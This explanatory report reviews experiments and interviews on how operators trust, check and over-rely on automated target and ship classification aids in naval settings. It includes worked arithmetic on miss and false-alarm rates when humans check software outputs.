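Experiments with trained people are smaller and less conclusive. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* tested twelve soldiers who had to decide quickly whether to shoot at targets that could be friendly or enemy. Neither poor visibility nor the aid's reliability significantly changed how many enemies they missed, and using the aid hardly slowed them down. With twelve people, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Another experiment gave 22 operators of uncrewed aircraft either a reliable or an unreliable target identification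 system. Trust in the two systems differed less than the researchers had expected, and fatigue seemed to alter the effect.

The kind of error the software makes also affects how people respond to it. Researchers distinguish *compliance*, acting when the machine raises an alarm, from *reliance*, carrying on with other work while it is silent. Early experiments suggested that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance, more or less separately. In 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found that false alarms reduced both, while misses reduced only reliance.

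This complicates the choice of the software's threshold. In the table's third row, only about 2 percent of flags are real threats. That threshold minimises expected loss if the operator investigates every flag, but an operator who has chased 50 false alarms may start to ignore flags. If that happens, the real hit rate will be much lower than 96 percent. A threshold chosen without measuring how crews respond to it may therefore perform worse than expected.

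### One unreliable drone among four

A strike group receives classifications of varying quality from many sources. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes an experiment at George Mason University in which 161 students each supervised four simulated drones. The drones flew to targets by themselves, and software labelled the vehicles there as enemy or friendly. Participants could either accept a label without looking at a photograph, or look at one for up to 2.5 seconds and then accept or reject the label.

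In half of the conditions, all four drones were always right, but in the other half the first drone was right only 70 percent of the time. The researchers also told some participants each drone's accuracy in advance and gave them feedback after every decision, while the others received neither.

Participants who had no information about the unreliable drone gave all four drones similar trust ratings and checked them about equally often. Shaw calls this *system-wide trust*, as opposed to trust that varies with the performance of each component. Participants who had the information appropriately trusted the unreliable drone less than the others, but their accuracy hardly improved.

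Checking every drone equally wastes effort when only one is unreliable. Suppose each of four drones labels 100 targets, the unreliable one makes 30 errors and the others make none, and an operator has time to open 100 photographs. Opening 25 from each drone would reveal 7.5 errors on average. Opening all 100 from the unreliable drone would reveal all 30, if every photograph is clear enough. A surface watch that receives labels from a Triton, a helicopter and a satellite must also decide how to divide its checks, usually without a published accuracy figure for any of them.

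The experiment also shows the opposite danger, that one bad source can lead people to distrust good ones that look similar. If a Triton's software wrongly labels several fishing boats as warships, a watch team might start to doubt correct labels from another aircraft. An experienced team might separate the sources better than the students, who had never worked with these drones. But Shaw's students failed to separate them fully even when the researchers stated the accuracy of each one.

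### Two maritime simulations

In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to sorting surface ships. Their final sample had 35 people, 88.6 percent of them students. Each participant completed a training scenario and three further scenarios of 12 minutes, with 30 vessels in each. Each vessel had seven features, such as whether its AIS transmitter was on, and the display marked suspicious features in red. Up to two red features meant "friendly", three or four meant "uncertain" and five or more meant "suspect". The features changed twice during a scenario, so participants had to recheck vessels they had already classified.

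Participants had no help from AI because the researchers wanted a baseline before adding a decision aid called Cognitive Shadow. Overall accuracy was about 81 percent. In the four scenarios, participants recognised 96 to 98 percent of the friendly vessels but only 60 to 75 percent of the suspects. When they called a vessel suspect, they were right about 90 percent of the time or more.

Schulze and colleagues interpret this as caution about labelling vessels as threats. But participants could have produced the same pattern by overlooking red features. Someone who overlooks each red feature one time in ten will count fewer than five on a vessel with exactly five about 41 percent of the time, and so won't classify it as suspect. Overlooking features can never make a friendly vessel seem suspect. The remedy depends on the explanation, since a lower threshold would correct for caution, while people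 who overlook features need help with counting.

Most of the missed suspects ended up as "uncertain" rather than "friendly", which in a strike group would probably still lead to a closer look. The results also slightly overstate performance, because the researchers excluded four people with unusually low scores. After each scenario, participants answered true-or-false questions about what they had seen. They were right 57 to 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and were overconfident on average.

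These figures give a rough idea of how much software could help. But the researchers also plan to use the baseline data to train Cognitive Shadow, which learns by imitating people's decisions. If it learned from these participants without correction, it could learn to miss suspects too, and its agreement with a human operator would then be weak evidence that the operator was right.

In the other simulation, participants classified ships while an automated pilot flew the aircraft. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, put 28 non-pilots with an average age of 23 in a flight simulator at Georgia Tech and had them look for armed ships among fishing and cargo vessels. One version of the automated pilot followed a search pattern and left the participant to steer around enemy weapons. The other avoided the weapons itself by calculating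 the smallest course change that would keep the aircraft outside every enemy ship's range.

The second version, which avoided danger, greatly reduced damage when there were many fast ships. But with many ships, only 44.4 percent of participants passed a question testing their awareness of the situation when they flew with this version, compared with 70.3 percent when they flew with the simpler pilot. With few ships, there was no difference. Eye trackers showed that people looked at the display just as much with both pilots, so looking at it did not guarantee that they took in what it showed.

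The drop from 70 to 44 percent is weaker evidence than it appears, because the questions differed. The researchers asked how many red ships had appeared after the busy scenario with the simpler pilot, but which quarter of the area had the fewest ships after the busy scenario with the other pilot. The second question may just have been harder.

When enemy ships' weapon ranges overlapped in this experiment, the software sometimes found no safe course. It gave no warning and continued towards the danger, and participants who did not take over suffered damage. People had reasonably come to depend on a function that nearly always worked, and the display did not show when it had failed. The Gettysburg's watch had the same problem with IFF.

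### What a second check adds

The share of threats that a crew misses after a person has checked the software is:

share missed = P(software misses) × P(person misses, given that the software has missed)

Suppose that the software misses 5 percent of threats and a person working alone misses 10 percent. If their errors are independent, the person also misses 10 percent of the threats that the software missed, so only 0.5 percent of all threats get past both. If the person accepts every output, they miss everything the software missed, and 5 percent of threats get through, the same as with no human check.

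Real crews fall between these limits. If a person examines half of the contacts independently and accepts the software's answer for the rest, the crew misses 2.75 percent. A person who carefully examines every contact may still make the same mistakes as the software, since both depend on the same radar image. A correlation of only 0.2 between their misses raises the crew's miss rate to about 1.8 percent, more than three times the rate for independent checks.

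People may be least likely to judge a classification for themselves when the crew most needs an independent check. In an experiment on target-recognition aids for soldiers, people relied more on the aid when targets were far away and hard to see. This is reasonable if the aid can identify such targets better than they can. But an image that is too blurred for an operator may also be too blurred for the classifier, and the operator would then be relying on a guess.

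The 0.5 percent figure also holds only if the crew responds to a contact when *either* the software or the person flags it. The result is quite different if *both* must flag it. The following table uses the earlier mix of 10 ships of interest among 1,000. The software wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990, and the person, working independently, wrongly flags 10 percent.

| Rule | Ships of interest missed, out of 10 | Others flagged, out of 990 |
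|---|---|---|
| Accept every software output | 0.5 | About 50 |
| Respond if either flags the ship | 0.05 | About 144 |
| Respond only if both flag it | 1.45 | About 5 |

Acting when either the person or the machine flags a contact reduces misses, while requiring both to agree reduces false alarms. Neither rule reduces both kinds of error. A strike group would normally prefer the "either" rule for deciding which ships deserve a closer look, but would want both to agree before it fires, except in the last seconds of a missile attack. An organisation that simply requires "human confirmation" has chosen the second rule, perhaps without noticing that it increases misses.

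Under the "either" rule, the person has to examine all 1,000 ships, including those the software classifies as harmless, so the software no longer saves any time. A compromise is to check every flagged ship and a random sample of the unflagged ones. With a sample of 100 from roughly 940 unflagged ships, the crew would be unlikely to find the one that the software missed, but over many flights the samples would show whether the miss rate was rising.

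Asking the operator to classify a contact before seeing the software's label would also make the check more independent. It would not help with a bad sensor, and it takes longer, so it suits distant ships better than aircraft. A navy could measure the benefit directly by planting known errors in a training exercise and counting how many the operators catch. That number corresponds to the second probability in the formula. A team's overall accuracy does not reveal it, because if the software is right 95 percent of the time, an operator who accepts every label without checking will also score 95 percent.

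### Helping people trust the right outputs

The simplest method is to tell operators how reliable the software is. The Canadian experiments support this, since people estimated the aid's reliability badly and used it more appropriately once they knew how reliable it was. Shaw's results are less encouraging, because participants' trust ratings changed more than their performance. In a related Canadian experiment, delaying updates by ten seconds greatly reduced the value of a display that tracked friendly soldiers, even when participants knew about the delay, because they still could not tell where the soldiers were at that moment.

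Someone checking a flag needs to know how often the classifier's flags are right. In the earlier Triton example, this was only 16 percent of the time, even though the classifier was 95 percent accurate overall. Manufacturers and armed forces may not disclose either figure. In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, Jamieson said that organisations regard the reliability of their aids as "sensitive information". That is a good reason to withhold the figure from an enemy, but not from the operator.

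A display can show confidence for each classification instead of one figure for the whole system. The Canadian team compared ways of doing this for the rifle aid. Participants became better at telling friends from enemies when a graphic faded as reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol showed both the identification and its reliability than when the display showed them separately. The combined symbol presumably helps because a busy person cannot read the identification without also seeing how reliable it is.

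This method depends on the software predicting when it is likely to be wrong. Schulze and colleagues plan to give Cognitive Shadow a second model that learns in which situations the first one makes mistakes, but they have not yet published tests of it with operators. Such a model can recognise familiar kinds of difficulty, but the software may still assign high confidence to wrong classifications when a submarine is of a new type or a receiver is failing. Checking a confidence display also takes a lot of data. To establish that labels marked "90 percent" are right between 85 and 95 percent of the time, testers need roughly 140 such labels for which they know the correct classification.

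Access to the sensor data lets an operator look for errors that the software cannot recognise. In Shaw's experiment, however, everyone could open the photographs, but participants who did not know which drone was unreliable did not concentrate on its photographs. The data must also help the operator distinguish between possible classifications. In another experiment that Bryant describes, the false-alarm rate rose when friendly soldiers might carry an obvious feature that normally marked an enemy, and participants missed more enemies when the features that marked them were uncertain. An operator who sees a military radar's signal beside a fishing boat's AIS message can recognise the conflict, but may not be able to resolve it.

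The for-and-against display that the TADMUS team built after the Vincennes shootdown is a compromise. It takes less time to read than raw data, but software or a person has to select the evidence it shows.

The argument for having operators practice with failures is strong, but there is less direct evidence for it. If a classifier makes a serious error once in 1,000 contacts, an operator who trains on 100 contacts has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing one, so instructors have to introduce errors deliberately. In the Georgia Tech study, people who experienced a failure said afterwards that they trusted the automated pilot less. Agbeyibor and colleagues consider this lower trust more appropriate, but they did not report whether those people became quicker to take over.

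Practice can also lead operators to expect too many failures. If the software fails on one training contact in ten, they may expect the same rate at sea and waste time rechecking correct labels. Instructors can reduce this risk by stating the real failure rate and by using failures with recognisable causes, such as a length estimate based on the wrong heading. Operators who have learned to spot that cause have a better idea of which labels to doubt.

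General familiarity with AI does not replace practice with a particular system. In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to follow it too readily, a tendency that levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public who faced no military consequences, so the results are better evidence of the attitudes recruits might bring than of how a trained watch team would behave. Even so, they suggest that a short introductory course could do harm.

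Feedback on past classifications should, in principle, let operators learn how reliable a system is. Shaw's informed participants received feedback after every decision and calibrated their trust better. But they had also been given the accuracy figures beforehand, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the feedback from that of the figures. Bryant points out that existing identification aids help soldiers to monitor and act, but not to learn afterwards.

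Crews at sea get one-sided feedback because they inspect the contacts that the software flags and usually leave the others alone. With the earlier figures, a crew that inspected all 59 flagged ships would find about 50 false alarms but would not learn of any ships the software had missed (0.5 on average). The crew would conclude that the software raises too many false alarms, although the more dangerous errors were among the ships it never checked. Inspecting the random sample of unflagged ships would partly correct this, as would a later comparison with port records, which could confirm the identity of many merchant ships days after the flight. Crews hunting submarines may never get such feedback.

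None of these methods is clearly best, and they deal with different problems. For surface ships, a sensible starting point would be one symbol showing both the label and its confidence, with the image one click away, along with training on planted errors. For a missile 80 seconds away, operators have no time to check an image, and a clear warning that IFF is not working would be more useful than any confidence figure.

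### What operators say they want

Dorton and Harper, whose account of a false alarm aboard a carrier appeared earlier, asked people with experience of naval intelligence to describe events that made them gain or lose trust in an AI tool. They collected nine stories, four about gaining trust and five about losing it. Users' ability to understand what the tool was doing mattered in eight of the stories, including all five about losing trust. The tool's usefulness mattered in six. Errors and false alarms came up in three of the stories about losing trust, and nobody mentioned predictability in any of the nine.

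One collector of radio signals had worked out that a system was good at drawing attention to signals but poor at classifying them, so the collector kept using it to notice signals and discounted its classifications. This calibrated trust came from knowing how the system worked rather than from an overall score. Other analysts said they could trust a tool that was sometimes wrong if they knew why.

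The interviews record opinions and memories, and nine stories cannot show how common such experiences are. People may also overestimate how well they understand a tool. Still, the operators mainly wanted explanations, while most of the experiments tested statements or displays of reliability.

A U.S. Naval Institute opinion article on autonomous wingmen bases its proposals on how aviators learn to trust one another. It argues that the Navy should certify AI only for a specific aircraft and mission, much as an F/A-18 pilot is not qualified to fly a P-8. It also recommends that aviators start training with autonomous aircraft in flight school and that the aircraft report their own faults. The article calls for "humility" in AI, by which it means that aviators should know which conditions make its judgment less reliable and how it will respond to them.

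The comparison with pilots is useful but limited. A pilot's skills rarely change quickly, but a five-minute software update might make a sonar classifier's certificate out of date. A pilot can also say that a contact looks odd without being able to explain why, while software gives such a warning only if someone has designed it to.

*Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 12 employees of the research company Sonalysts who had military backgrounds and experience of command and control. The survey was about designing a research simulator, so it does not show what a watchstander wants from a ship classifier. Dorton and Harper also worked at Sonalysts, so the two sources are less independent than they look.

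The respondents accepted that experiments need not copy a military setting, provided that teams have to process a lot of data to reach complex decisions. They wanted "teams of teams" that could communicate by voice, by text and face to face. Most of the experiments above instead involve one person working alone with one aid, so they leave out how a shouted report, a handover or a junior sailor's reluctance to speak can affect a check.

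Testing real teams is difficult. The Canadian project planned to finish with a field trial, and its manager looked at Bold Quest Plus, an exercise in Florida in July 2008. The exercise offered no way to measure the relevant decisions directly, and the forward air controllers, whose judgments mattered most, produced no data because they were helping to run it. Organisers of other exercises were reluctant to change their training plans for an experiment, and the project cancelled the trial.
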